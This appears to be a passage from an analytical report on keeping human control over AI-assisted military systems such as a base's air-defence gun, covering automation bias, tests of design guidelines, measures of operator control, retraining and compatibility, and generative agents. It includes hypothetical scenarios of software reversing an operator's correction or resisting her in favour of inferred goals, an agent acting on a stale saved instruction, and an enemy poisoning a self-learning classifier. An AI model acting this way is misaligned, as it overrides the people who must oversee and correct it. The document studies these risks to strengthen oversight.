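Designers can also give the machine less to do. The gun fires unless its operator vetoes the shot, and a simple change would be to require her approval instead. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlling up to four drones performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when it needed their approval than when they had a veto. But requiring approval makes every action wait for a person, who becomes a bottleneck as the number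 of drones grows. Other research found that a veto arrangement improved performance in scheduling tasks.

Requiring someone to approve a plan doesn't ensure that they think about it. Dunlap and colleagues built a system in which participants approved plans for combat drones, and found that participants fell into the habit of accepting proposals that were usually correct. At higher levels of automation, participants destroyed more objects that weren't targets.

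An experiment that compared three aids with manual control had a similar result. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. People who used the most automated aid did worse when they had to return to manual control, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three. Reducing the degree of automation therefore seems to preserve people's skills more reliably than it prevents blind acceptance. Removing the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did, leaves operators nothing to accept blindly, but an operator facing a dozen tracks may then be too slow.

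### Calibration or relationship

All these remedies fit the standard view that better information or training will calibrate people's trust. This view is practical because testers can measure calibration by counting how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

Chiou and Lee agree that people need the right information at the right time but think this solves only part of the problem. In a complex task, some uncertainty remains whatever the display shows, and somebody still has to make a difficult decision. A person with too much information may grow tired of deciding, hand the work to the machine and stop feeling responsible for it. They argue that trust develops through repeated interactions between person and machine, so researchers should study the two together instead of scoring each separately.

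Suppose an operator at the base marks a track as friendly and the software changes it back to hostile two seconds later. The classifier's accuracy and the information on the screen haven't changed, but she has learned that correcting the software is pointless. If that happens every night for a month, she will probably stop trying. A calibration test on her first day wouldn't detect this.

To make the idea testable, Chiou and Lee propose measuring "responsivity", a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They give five working criteria for it. The machine should have the resources for its task and give timely warning when it lacks them. It should detect when the person misses a signal, make the division of work clear, and interpret its surroundings. It should also put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the operator's goals when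 the two conflict.

The last of these criteria could weaken human control. If the operator wants to hold fire and the software infers that the commander would want the base defended, following the criterion could lead the software to resist her. Chiou and Lee would need to say who settles such a conflict, and how quickly. There is also much less evidence for their criteria than for calibration. Chiou and Lee started from 15 known problems in human-machine work and report substantial support in the existing literature, but they had not yet tested their rubric with participants.

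A buyer can't reject a console for poor responsivity until someone shows that different assessors score responsivity similarly. But Chiou and Lee are right that trust changes, and a project can act on that now by repeating its calibration tests after a week, a month and six months of use.

### From students to trained crews

Most of these results come from students or civilians doing short, simple tasks. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish their whole survey, well within the first half-hour, when Mackworth's participants performed best. An experiment that short can't show how an operator behaves at four in the morning after weeks of correct labels. The aircraft experiments measured only one form of over-reliance, following bad advice. They couldn't test whether people fail to act when the system gives no warning, as would happen if the classifier labelled an enemy drone as friendly.

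Expertise may reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't always prevent it. The cadets did better than civilians, though most cadets have never commanded anyone in combat, and Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants and mid-career officers. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that interfaces contribute to over-reliance even among highly trained pilots. One participant in the strike-planning experiment was an experienced US Air Force officer whose career had taught him to trust computer-made plans. Boussemart and colleagues report that he regarded the planner's answer as good enough. This habit worked with a planner that never broke the rules, but it could be dangerous with a system that does.

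The findings on capacity probably apply best to military use, because Navy personnel took part and the console resembled the intended one. The exact rates at which people follow wrong advice are the least transferable, because they depend on how hard the task is, how often the aid fails, and what happens to someone who rejects good advice.

These results are even harder to apply to language models, which neither the cadets nor the civilians used. Their adviser gave a one-word answer, which they could check against the shape of a wing. An analyst who asks a language model to summarise 40 intelligence reports gets several paragraphs, and she would have to read the reports to check the summary fully. Horowitz and Kahn mention models that cite articles that don't exist, an error she could catch only by looking for the article.

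To test how well officers and analysts cope, researchers could give them summaries of realistic length, some containing a single false statement that matters to the decision. One group would write down its own view of the main reports before seeing the summary, a second would see the summary at once, and a third would work without a model. The researchers would count how many people found the false statement and how many changed true statements by mistake, and would record how long each group took. The experiment would also have to run for several weeks with errors in only a few summaries, because people who expect a trick in every summary will read much more carefully than analysts normally do.

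## How the guidelines themselves are tested

An experiment can show that a display feature helps people catch mistakes, but designers work from written guidelines, which they have to turn into features. Suppose two firms build consoles for the air base under the guideline "Show the main reasons for each recommendation." One console shows the missing transponder reply and the patrol due at 21:40. The other shows that the track's size and speed match an enemy drone, though they match the base's own drone equally well. Both consoles follow the guideline, but only the first helps the operator judge whose drone it is.

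Testing a system is therefore different from testing the guideline behind it. If a crew does well on the better console, the reason could be the guideline, a designer who would have thought of the flight schedule anyway, or easy scenarios. If a crew does badly on the other one, the guideline could be wrong or just too loose. To learn about the guideline, researchers have to look at several designers and several designs, and ask four questions:

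- Can designers understand the guideline and tell it apart from the others on the list?
- Do assessors who examine the same system agree on whether it meets the guideline?
- Does following the guideline change what a team builds?
- Do people have better control over the changed design?

Clear wording and agreement among assessors are useful, but assessors could all agree that a console meets a clearly worded guideline even though the console gives its operator no reason to press Stop.

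### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out Microsoft's 18 rules for civilian products that use AI, such as "Support efficient dismissal" and "Make clear why the system did what it did". *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared guidelines from Google, Apple and Microsoft, and found that only Microsoft explained how its researchers had developed and evaluated its guidelines.

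| Stage | Who took part | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The research team | Grouped 168 candidates from products, articles and papers into 35 concepts, then filtered them | 20 guidelines |
| First trial | 11 team members | Spent an hour looking for examples in 13 products or features | 18 guidelines |
| User study | 49 practitioners | Looked for examples in 20 popular products | Nine guidelines reworded |
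| Expert check | 11 experts from one company | Compared the old and new wording | All nine rewordings kept |

The team filtered out advice that nobody could design for directly, such as "build trust". After the first trial, they also cut some advice that matters more for weapons than for shopping sites. Their list of 20 had a separate guideline on telling the user when to take control, but they found few examples of it in products such as email, photo albums and web search, so they merged it into a broader one about what a system should do when in doubt. They dropped the advice to be especially conservative at the beginning because they couldn't observe it in an interface. A weapons buyer would want both on the list. Amershi and colleagues say that high-risk areas, such as semi-autonomous vehicles and robot-assisted surgery, may need specialised guidelines.

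In the user study, each practitioner examined one feature of a familiar product, such as a music app's recommendations. They had an example of each guideline being applied and violated, and a week to do about an hour's work. They decided whether each guideline applied to the feature, gave examples, and rated how clearly the product followed or broke it. They also rated how clearly each guideline was worded. After removing duplicates and correcting misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 in between and 106 answers of "does not apply".

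The study shows fairly well whether designers understand the guidelines. Practitioners mistook one guideline for another 56 times, and 13 of these mistakes involved the guidelines on what a system can do, how well it can do it, and why it did what it did. The researchers reworded all three, but five of the 11 experts still found it hard to tell "what" from "how well". A contractor with the same difficulty could list the drones its classifier recognises on the console at the base but leave out how often the classifier is wrong.

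There is less evidence about whether assessors agree. One participant thought the guideline about social bias didn't apply to a navigation app. Another found that an app in the same category violated it by assuming that everyone who walks is healthy. Amershi and colleagues don't report how often people who examined the same product reached the same verdict, which a buyer would need to know before putting a guideline in a contract.

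Even a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two inspectors check a console against 25 guidelines. Each decides that it meets 20 of them, and they give the same verdict on 19, or 76 per cent. If each had passed 80 per cent of the guidelines at random, they would still have agreed 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

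κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A score of one means perfect agreement and zero means agreement no better than chance. Agreement here was low enough that a contractor who failed this inspection might pass with a different inspector.

Amershi and colleagues counted both applications and violations as evidence that a guideline was relevant. This shows that the guidelines concern things designers recognise in real products, but not that the advice is good. A rule to make every button blue would also produce plenty of applications and violations, although practitioners might have objected that it shouldn't apply. The researchers did not study how designers use the guidelines in their work, and left that to future research.

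A later method comes closer to testing the effect of following a guideline. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, compared how people see a product that applies a guideline with how they see one that violates it. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) describes such a study with 1,043 participants, divided among 18 experiments, one for each guideline. Participants read short descriptions of the two products. Some read about AI that worked well, and others about AI that worked less well. In the 16 experiments that succeeded, participants generally saw the product that applied the guideline as more useful.

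This method takes few resources, and a team can use it before building anything. But participants judged products they had only read about, and people don't always like what helps them, as the experiment with AI advice about meals showed. An operator who reads about two consoles might well prefer the one that takes less effort to use.

### Two military cases

Australian defence researchers published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, drawing on a single workshop. It has 20 topics under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) reports the first formal application of the method, to an imagined command system through which one operator would direct many uncrewed vehicles. The imagined system was modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research system that let one operator manage 17 vehicles in a 2018 exercise.

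One person did the analysis in about eight weeks. The analyst read documents, interviewed six specialists and watched a demonstration of Allied IMPACT, then examined the imagined system under each of the 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios about ethical risks. Kate Devitt, one of the specialists and a co-author of the trial, had helped write the method. Her involvement makes the trial a weak test of whether other people could follow the method from the text alone, though it was sensible for a first attempt because she could explain what the method meant.

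The analysis found problems that a designer could act on. The operator of the imagined system picks from a menu of ready-made "plays", such as searching an area. If the best response isn't on the menu, she can't choose it, but her superiors may still hold her accountable for the result. The main standards and policies don't cover this issue of freedom of choice. The analyst also considered software that shows an operator less information when she is under stress. She might concentrate better, but it would be unclear whether she was accountable for a decision that depended on information she hadn't seen.

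The trial also gives some evidence about whether people can understand the method. Gaetjens and colleagues ask for a glossary, because the method uses words such as "governance" and "accountability" in unusual ways. They used parts of one of its three tools and want more detail on all three. They also suggest rating each topic's risk from one to three at the start, so a team with little time can concentrate on the most serious risks.

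A trial with one analyst can't show whether assessors would agree. Gaetjens and colleagues report that their use of the method changed considerably during the work, and they count this flexibility as a strength. It helps somebody exploring a new system, but it is a drawback for a buyer comparing two bids, because two assessors who each adapted the method could reach different conclusions about the same console. The trial also couldn't show that the method leads to a better system, because nobody had built the system and testing the scenarios was outside the trial's scope.

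*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark. Its definition of human agency is close to that of human control: people must be able to understand and foresee what a system will do, decide on a suitable action in time, and act in a way that can affect its use. The project consulted 49 experts in politics and ethics, technology, law, the armed forces and civil society, who answered open-ended surveys, gave interviews or attended one of two workshops. The team then drafted the toolkit, sent it to the 21 workshop participants for comment and revised it.

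The toolkit lists 54 practices, most of them sorted into nine stages of a system's life. Eleven belong to the stage before development starts, when planners decide what a system is for and where people should be able to intervene. The project acknowledges that defence organisations already follow many of the practices for other military systems.

AutoPractices drew on a wider range of people than NATO's research group did, with contributors from every region of the world. But the project chose them for their expertise and asked them which practices sustain human agency, so the toolkit records what experts recommend. The field is also small. For example, Jonathan Kwik, one of the named contributors, also wrote the account of control under five headings.

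Some of the advice would be fairly easy to check. For instance, an assessor can find out whether a team involved users in designing the interface. "Use appropriate datasets" is much harder to check because two assessors could disagree about what "appropriate" means. The project's third stage, labelled "implementation", consisted of drafting and revising the toolkit. None of the four stages described in the project's account involved using the practices to design a system. One of the practices is for testers to use precise metrics in various scenarios instead of merely following a checklist, which would also be a good way to test the toolkit.

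### Whether guidance changes a design

A team can agree with every guideline without changing what it builds. One way to find out whether guidelines affect designs is to ask designers. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, 2023) reports interviews with 31 practitioners, including designers and product managers, about their use of Google's People + AI Guidebook. Interviews like these can reveal uses that a guidebook's writers never expected. They are less reliable for showing what the guidebook changed, because a designer may not remember whether an idea came from it or from a colleague.

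*RAI Guidelines* (2023) describes a trial in which researchers at Nokia Bell Labs compared a set of guidelines with Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist. Fourteen AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers considered how the guidelines could apply to their own AI projects. A trial like this can show which document is easier to use, but not which would lead to a better product.

Guidance can also go out of date. *What Should I Do?* (2026) reports a survey of software developers about guidelines for using AI in their work, and a second survey a year later to check whether the guidelines had lasted. The researchers kept all of them, which is encouraging because the tools changed a great deal in that year. But 60 per cent of participants in the second survey rated themselves highly experienced with AI tools, so their opinions may not match those of an engineer at a weapons firm who is new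 to them.

Two teams that say they followed the same guidelines may have done different things. Microsoft's web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* offers a workbook in which a team decides which guidelines to prioritise and how to implement them. One team might apply all 18 and another five, so researchers who compare such teams have to record which guidelines each team used.

A defence project could check with little extra work how the guidelines affect its own design. The team would save its drawings of the console before going through the guidelines, then draw the console again afterwards. Someone from another project, who didn't know which version came first, would list the differences that affect the operator. If the only difference was a larger font, the guidelines had little influence on that console.

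### Measuring control itself

Researchers must measure human control to show that a guideline improves it, but they haven't settled how. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, reports no consensus on how to put meaningful human control into practice. Testers can measure parts of it, such as how well an operator predicts what a weapon will do next.

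*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) treats meaningful human control as a design problem. It reports a TNO experiment comparing three proposed designs for a team made up of a person and a software agent. The designs differ in how much the agent does by itself, and the agent also explains its reasoning. This approach suits a designer, who can't change the operator's character but can change who decides what. However, if researchers vary the agent's autonomy and its explanations together, they can't tell which one made the difference.

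Any such comparison also depends on what the researchers record. They can easily ask people how much control they felt, but people can feel in control of something they don't influence. Testers at the base could check this by secretly disconnecting the Stop button in some simulated raids. If an operator reports as much control in those raids as in the others, her answers are a poor measure of her actual control.

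Counting mistakes has a different weakness, because a better classifier means the gun shoots down fewer friendly drones even if the operator is asleep. Testers can isolate the operator's contribution by running the same simulated raids with nobody at the console and then with an operator. As an invented example, suppose the gun by itself would fire at 170 enemy drones and eight friendly ones. Three operators then take turns at the console.

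| Operator | Wrong shots stopped | Right shots stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 8 (0%) | 0 of 170 (0%) | 0 points |
| Stops half of everything | 4 of 8 (50%) | 85 of 170 (50%) | 0 points |
| Checks the flight schedule | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 170 (2%) | 61 points |

The last column is the share of wrong shots the operator stops minus the share of right shots the operator stops. It is zero for an operator who never intervenes and for one who intervenes blindly, even though blind intervention greatly changes what the gun does. A good guideline should raise this figure for most operators.

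The figure is very rough because, with only eight friendly drones, one more mistake would move it by about 12 points. The measure also leaves out enemy drones that the software failed to notice, and it can't show why an operator scored badly. She may have had no way to stop a shot, or she may have had one and judged wrongly. Testers can separate these two causes by telling her beforehand which track is friendly. If the gun still fires at it, the problem is in the console.

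### Certifying the crew and the console together

These measurements describe an operator and a console as a pair. Heijnen and colleagues similarly want developers to check that the whole system, including trained people as well as AI, meets its specification and behaves as intended. A certificate for the human-machine team would go further than they do, because the buyer would approve a crew and its console as a unit after a joint test.

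There is a good case for such a certificate. A console can pass its tests with the manufacturer's best operators and fail with a crew that arrived last week. A crew can do well in training and then stop intervening under a commander who questions every Stop. Armies already test tank crews together on the gunnery range, because soldiers who are good individually may not work well as a crew.

A certificate describes a team only as it was on one day. If three people work at the console and each stays for two years, one leaves every eight months on average, and a certificate that names them would lapse each time. The certificate may also become out of date if the classifier is retrained, or if the base moves its gun from the desert to a port, where the crew sees different traffic. Heijnen and colleagues point out that people, AI and their surroundings all change and adapt to one another, so they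 call for regular reviews and adjustments throughout a system's life.

A certificate could instead cover every crew that has completed a certain course. Testers would then need 29 crews to pass without a failure, just as they needed 29 operators for the time limit. That is 87 people for a three-person console, probably more than any one base could spare.

Civil aviation avoids much of this by keeping the two approvals separate. Regulators certify a type of airliner and license each pilot to fly that type. Two pilots who have never met can fly together because they have learnt the same procedures. Separate approvals would work for the base's routine tasks, such as setting the gun's sector, but they would miss the commander who discourages Stops, because neither the console's certification nor the operator's licence covers him.

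A certificate with stated limits seems the best compromise. It would specify the crew's minimum training, the software version, the maximum number of simultaneous tracks and the type of terrain. A change in any of these would lead to a short new test involving the commander.

### Comparing designs made with and without a guideline

The most direct test of guidelines would be to compare designs made with and without their advice. Neither the Australian trial nor the AutoPractices toolkit does this, so neither shows that its advice gives an operator more control.

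To test the guidelines, researchers would give several design teams the same brief for a console. Half the teams would also get the guidelines. The other half would get an ordinary design manual and the same amount of time to study it, since any team may design a better console if it spends longer thinking about the operator. Crews who didn't know which teams had the guidelines would then try each console in the same simulated raids, and the researchers would compare how many wrong shots and how many right ones the crews stopped.

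The cost depends mainly on the number of teams. Testing one console on 200 operators gives a precise result for that console but says little about what other teams would do with the same guidelines. A common rule of thumb gives the number of teams needed in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect:

teams in each half ≈ 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the improvement the guidelines produce, divided by the standard deviation of the teams' results, which measures how much those results normally vary. If the improvement is as large as the standard deviation, the researchers need 16 teams in each half, or 32 in all. If it is half as large, they need 128 in all, and no defence ministry will pay that many firms to build the same console.

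Mock-ups would make the study affordable, because an operator can judge a simulated track on a laptop. Researchers could also have each team design a console and then revise it, giving half the teams the guidelines before the revision. Comparing each team's two versions removes much of the variation due to team skill, so researchers would need fewer teams. The teams without the guidelines show how much revision alone improves a design.

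A ministry with less money could test one guideline at a time. It could ask ten designers to apply "Show the main reasons for each recommendation" to the console at the base, and have crews try all ten versions. If two versions help the crews and the other eight show only that the track's size and speed match an enemy drone, the ministry should rewrite the guideline to require reasons the operator can check.

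## Systems that learn or are updated after fielding

Trial results and a crew's experience are specific to one version of the software. Suppose the operators at the air base have learned that the classifier mistakes returning patrol drones for enemy ones in heavy rain, so they call the tower whenever it rains. The manufacturer then installs a retrained classifier that works well in rain but makes different mistakes. The console looks the same, but the operators' most useful habit no longer helps them.

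Two NATO lists sort AI systems by how they work, which doesn't show whether a system will change after it enters service. An armed force could freeze a deep network for ten years or retrain it every week. NATO STO's HFM-330 report classifies AI by generation, covering planning and search algorithms, deep learning and generative AI, with a separate heading for distributed AI. An older list, described in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), has much the same first two types, but its third is AI that uses models of its social environment to understand and interact with it.

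Designers therefore also need to classify systems by what changes after fielding. The table shows which of NATO's six dimensions of control each kind of change weakens most.

| Case | Example at the base | Dimensions that weaken most |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at fielding | The classifier stays the same, but the base buys new drones | Predicting behaviour |
| Retrained at intervals | The manufacturer sends a new classifier every month | Predicting behaviour, understanding the system |
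| Learns during use | The classifier adjusts itself after every track | Predicting behaviour, understanding the system, ability to affect it |
| Adapts to its operator | The console hides evidence that she seldom opens | Freedom of choice, understanding the situation |
| Generative model or agent | An assistant plans the night's work from typed instructions and saved messages | Predicting behaviour, understanding the system, time to decide |

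### Frozen models and ordinary automation

There is a good argument that a frozen model needs only the existing guidance for automation. Testers can replay the same radar track and get the same label, and crews have years to learn where the model fails. The advice on workload, vigilance and time limits came from automation research anyway, as Miller noticed.

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) support part of this argument. They describe supervisory control as a cycle in which a person plans the task, programs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. They call this "negative control" because the person steps in only to correct something that has gone wrong. They consider it sufficient for lower levels of autonomy and for "traditional" AI, meaning systems not built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models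 behind chatbots. But they also list serious problems with supervising any automation, including over-trust and operators who lose track of what is happening, so their claim that negative control is sufficient seems too strong.

A frozen model's error rate can also rise when its inputs change. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2 per cent of the base's old drones and 30 per cent of a new type that wasn't in its training data. If one friendly flight in 100 uses the new type, the overall error rate is about 2.3 per cent. If one in ten does, it is 4.8 per cent, roughly double, although the software is the same and the operators have had no reason to expect a change.

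The established guidance is therefore adequate for a frozen model's screens, staffing and time limits, as long as someone keeps comparing the conditions of use with those of testing. The UK Ministry of Defence's duty to check that a system stays within its operational design domain formally covers this, but Tsamados and colleagues point out that people can't specify every relevant condition in a complex environment. At the base, a simple precaution would be to test the classifier on each new type of friendly drone before that type first flies.

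### How a better model can make a worse team

Retraining changes where a model fails as well as how often. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these new errors, so she may make wrong decisions about patients she used to judge correctly.

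Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose testers at the base replay 100 recorded tracks. The old classifier is right on 90 and the new one on 94, but the new one fails six that the old one got right. That leaves 84 tracks that both classify correctly.

compatibility = 84 / 90 ≈ 93%

This score is the lowest possible for those accuracies, even though it sounds good. If the old classifier is right on 90 of 100 tracks and the new one on 94, both must be right on at least 84. Here, the new classifier has corrected all ten of the old one's mistakes but made six that the old one did not. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of new errors as well as the score.

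An update's effect on the team depends on how well the operator knew the old classifier. Suppose the old classifier made ten mistakes in 100 tracks, all in rain, and the operator caught every one by calling the tower, so the team was right on all 100. The update fixes those ten mistakes but adds six in clear weather. She still calls the tower in rain and accepts the six new mistakes, so the team is right on 94. With an operator who never checked anything, the team improves from 90 to 94. The update makes the team worse, at least for a while, if the operator used to catch more than four of the ten old mistakes.

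Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which workers hired online decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting the advice earned a worker four cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing. The researchers had chosen the defective objects at random, so workers could not learn to spot them and could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

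Each game had 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent at round 75. For one group of workers, the pattern of Marvin's errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update that narrowed the pattern, for instance from blue squares to small blue squares. A third group got an update that introduced new errors.

The compatible update improved the teams' scores. The incompatible one left workers with lower scores than they would have had without an update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin. It hurt those who had already learned this, since a worker who accepted every recommendation would have gone from earning nothing on average to earning about one cent a round.

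Workers in the game learned after each decision whether it had been right, but an operator at the base has to wait for the debrief and may never find out. If relearning took all 75 of the remaining rounds, that would equal 15 nights at five tracks a night. If the manufacturer retrained the classifier every month, operators could then spend half their time on duty relearning.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. Using records on reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000. Average compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent, depending on the data and the type of model, so training on more data doesn't ensure compatibility. A weapon's classifier, however, should be much more accurate to begin with. A more accurate replacement can score as low as 40 per cent only if the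 old model was right less than about 63 per cent of the time. If the old model was right 90 per cent of the time, a more accurate one can't score below 89 per cent, so a contract that required at least 85 per cent compatibility would never reject it.

### Making updates more compatible

Developers can train an updated model to make fewer new errors. A learning algorithm normally adjusts a model to reduce its mistakes, regardless of which cases an earlier version got right. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty, whose size the developer chooses, for mistakes on cases the old model handled correctly. In their tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further reduced accuracy more.

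This is worth some sacrifice at the base. If the old classifier recognised friendly drones well in clear weather, operators have probably stopped checking those identifications, so new errors in those conditions are especially dangerous. The score counts all errors equally, though, so labelling a friendly drone HOSTILE counts the same as labelling a bird HOSTILE. A project could weight errors by their consequences before calculating the score.

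An update may introduce new errors and still be safe for a particular operator. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it adds no errors on cases where that person trusted the old model and the old model was right. An operator who has always checked large, slow tracks loses little if the new classifier starts to mislabel them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) builds on this idea and uses each user's history of cases to train and test an update.

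Updates tailored to one user suit a doctor with her own computer better than a crew that shares a console. Three operators may trust the classifier on different kinds of track, and giving each of them a separate version would confuse whoever takes over on the next shift. An update that adds no errors on anything the whole crew relies on would be safer, although it would limit how much the developer could improve the model.

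Checking for new errors doesn't need an operator, and a computer could do it in minutes after each retraining. If testers replay 299 recorded tracks that the old classifier got right and the new one also gets them all right, they can be 95 per cent confident that the new one misclassifies fewer than 1 per cent of similar tracks. The recordings have to resemble the traffic at the base, and they can't reveal errors on drones that nobody has flown yet.

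### What people notice after an update

An operator can't adapt to an update she doesn't know about. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice unannounced updates. In each of eight trials, participants searched a list of faces retrieved by software for other pictures of the person in a historical photograph. Each list came from one of two face recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, and the researchers didn't tell participants which one or whether it had changed.

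People had difficulty noticing the updates, even though the models affected what they did and how well they did it. In a separate two-week diary study, ten regular users of a website for identifying American Civil War photographs could switch between the two models, and they developed conflicting theories about how the models worked. At the base, one shift might likewise decide that the new classifier is bad at night and another that it is bad at identifying small drones, and each would pass its theory to the next recruits.

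Microsoft's guidelines advise product teams to notify users about changes and to limit disruptive ones. According to Mohanty and colleagues, developers often don't give useful notice because they would have to test the model thoroughly in every workflow where people use it, including some they never expected. A manufacturer with guns at 40 bases has the same difficulty, because it doesn't know what flies near each base.

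A notice that a system has been updated can also lead people to trust it too much. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that merely telling people a model had been updated could help repair their trust after failures. This is useful if the update fixed the problem, but otherwise the notice leads people to trust a system that is still unreliable.

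The notice at the base should therefore describe the new errors as well as the improvement. "Classifier updated 3 April" gives an operator no reason to change what she does. If the notice reads "Fewer mistakes in rain, but new mistakes on patrol drones with the large camera", she knows to check a particular kind of track. The manufacturer can write this notice from the replayed recordings.

Operators may also continue to distrust a system after an update has fixed its errors. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports experiments in which as few as five confident mistakes lowered people's trust in later interactions. When the mistakes affected one type of input, people lost trust in the system for that type. If a classifier confidently mislabels five patrol drones in April and an update corrects the fault in May, operators may still distrust correct labels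 in June. Crews therefore need to be told about the correction and to practise with the updated version.

### Models that learn during use

A classifier that learns during use could adjust to a new enemy drone on the night it appears, without waiting for a monthly update, but nobody has tested the version that is running. By the end of the operator's shift, her knowledge of the classifier's failures may be out of date, and so may the test report her commander relied on when he set the gun's limits.

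Existing advice is to keep humans in control of what a system learns. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* treats the choice of training examples as a form of prior control. Boardman and McNeish likewise include selecting suitable training data among the ways of keeping people in control. This works well before fielding, when engineers can examine the examples first. If a base's aircraft classifier learns during use, its examples come from whatever flies past, which an enemy can influence. The enemy could send harmless drones towards the base for a fortnight, flying them like the base's own patrols, until the classifier learned to label that pattern friendly.

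A designer can limit this risk by separating learning from use. A copy of the classifier learns from each night's tracks while the fielded version stays fixed. Engineers decide which tracks the copy may learn from, replay the recordings through it, and release it on a known date. In effect, people retrain the system at intervals instead of letting it learn during use. The base adapts more slowly, so an enemy with a new drone keeps his advantage until the next release. That delay seems acceptable for a weapon that fires unless somebody presses Stop.

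Reviewing what a system has learned is also part of the advice. Boardman and McNeish's examples of oversight after deployment include reviewing a system's behaviour to inform future training. A neural network has no new rule for a reviewer to read, so the reviewer can only compare its behaviour before and after the change. If the recordings used for the comparison contain no ambulances, the reviewer won't see that the classifier has started to mislabel them.

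The handbook on AI from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, says that adaptive systems are especially hard to test, validate and certify, and stresses conservative assumptions in high-stakes use. For the gun, a conservative assumption would be that any untested change has made the classifier worse. The commander would then keep the gun's limits narrow until someone showed that the classifier had not got worse.

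### Consoles that adapt to their operator

A console can adapt to its operator even if its classifier stays fixed. For example, it might record that an operator seldom opens the flight schedule and move the schedule to a menu to reduce clutter. If a patrol then returns one night with a dead transponder, the schedule, which has the one fact that would make her press Stop, is no longer in view. The Australian ethics trial identified a similar problem with software that hides information from an operator under stress.

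Designers can protect the operator by keeping the parts of the display that she needs for rare events in fixed positions. The console might rearrange maps and messages to suit her, but always show the flight schedule, the evidence for the label and the Stop button in the same places. She should also be able to switch the adaptation off. The next operator should start with a standard layout or their own, so that someone who takes over during a raid isn't using a console adapted to somebody else.

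Adaptation is riskier when the system learns from the operator's actions as if they were always correct. Suppose the classifier mislabels two friendly drones among 100 tracks, and the operator, out of automation bias, accepts every label. If the software learns from each Accept, it counts both mistakes as confirmed labels and may repeat them with more confidence. The classifier should learn only from tracks that somebody identified independently at the debrief, however much slower that is.

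### Generative models and agents

Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images or code, from patterns in its training data. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek as examples. An AI agent also carries out tasks. Scale, an American company that supplies AI to armed forces, describes agentic military systems as able to "plan, test, and execute multi-step actions under human authority". It suggests using them to sort sensor data and stress-test operational plans. Because Scale sells such systems, its paper is better evidence of what suppliers offer than of how well people control these systems.

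A generative model that has passed its tests can later behave differently without any retraining, for example because of an instruction it has saved. Suppose the base has an assistant that reads messages, drafts the night's plan and can change the gun's sector. During an exercise, an officer tells it to treat everything from the north as hostile, and it saves the instruction. The exercise ends on Friday and nobody deletes the instruction. On Monday the assistant, still following it, widens the gun's sector to cover the northern approach, just as friendly patrols are returning from there.

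Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision works less well for such systems because the models handle more data than a person can follow, may answer the same request differently each time, and can't reliably recognise or report their own limits. The models are also more capable than earlier automation but depend more on people to write instructions and check each answer. An operator therefore controls the system partly through her wording, and two operators who want the same plan may get different ones.

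An assistant whose answers vary is harder to test. If it handles a request correctly nine times in ten, one test has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Testers would have to repeat the request 29 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and then do the same for other wordings and other saved messages. The compatibility score is also hard to apply to plans, because two good plans can differ in every sentence. Testers could still compare versions on particular decisions, such as whether the plan allows fire across the village road.

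With an agent, small errors can also accumulate before anyone sees them. If it takes ten steps and has an independent 98 per cent chance of getting each one right, it has about an 82 per cent chance of completing the task without a mistake. A person who approves only the final result may have to find an error made nine steps earlier, but someone who has to approve every step may start accepting them out of habit. A sensible compromise is to require approval for the few steps that change something outside the computer, such as moving the gun's sector, and to let the agent read and draft freely.

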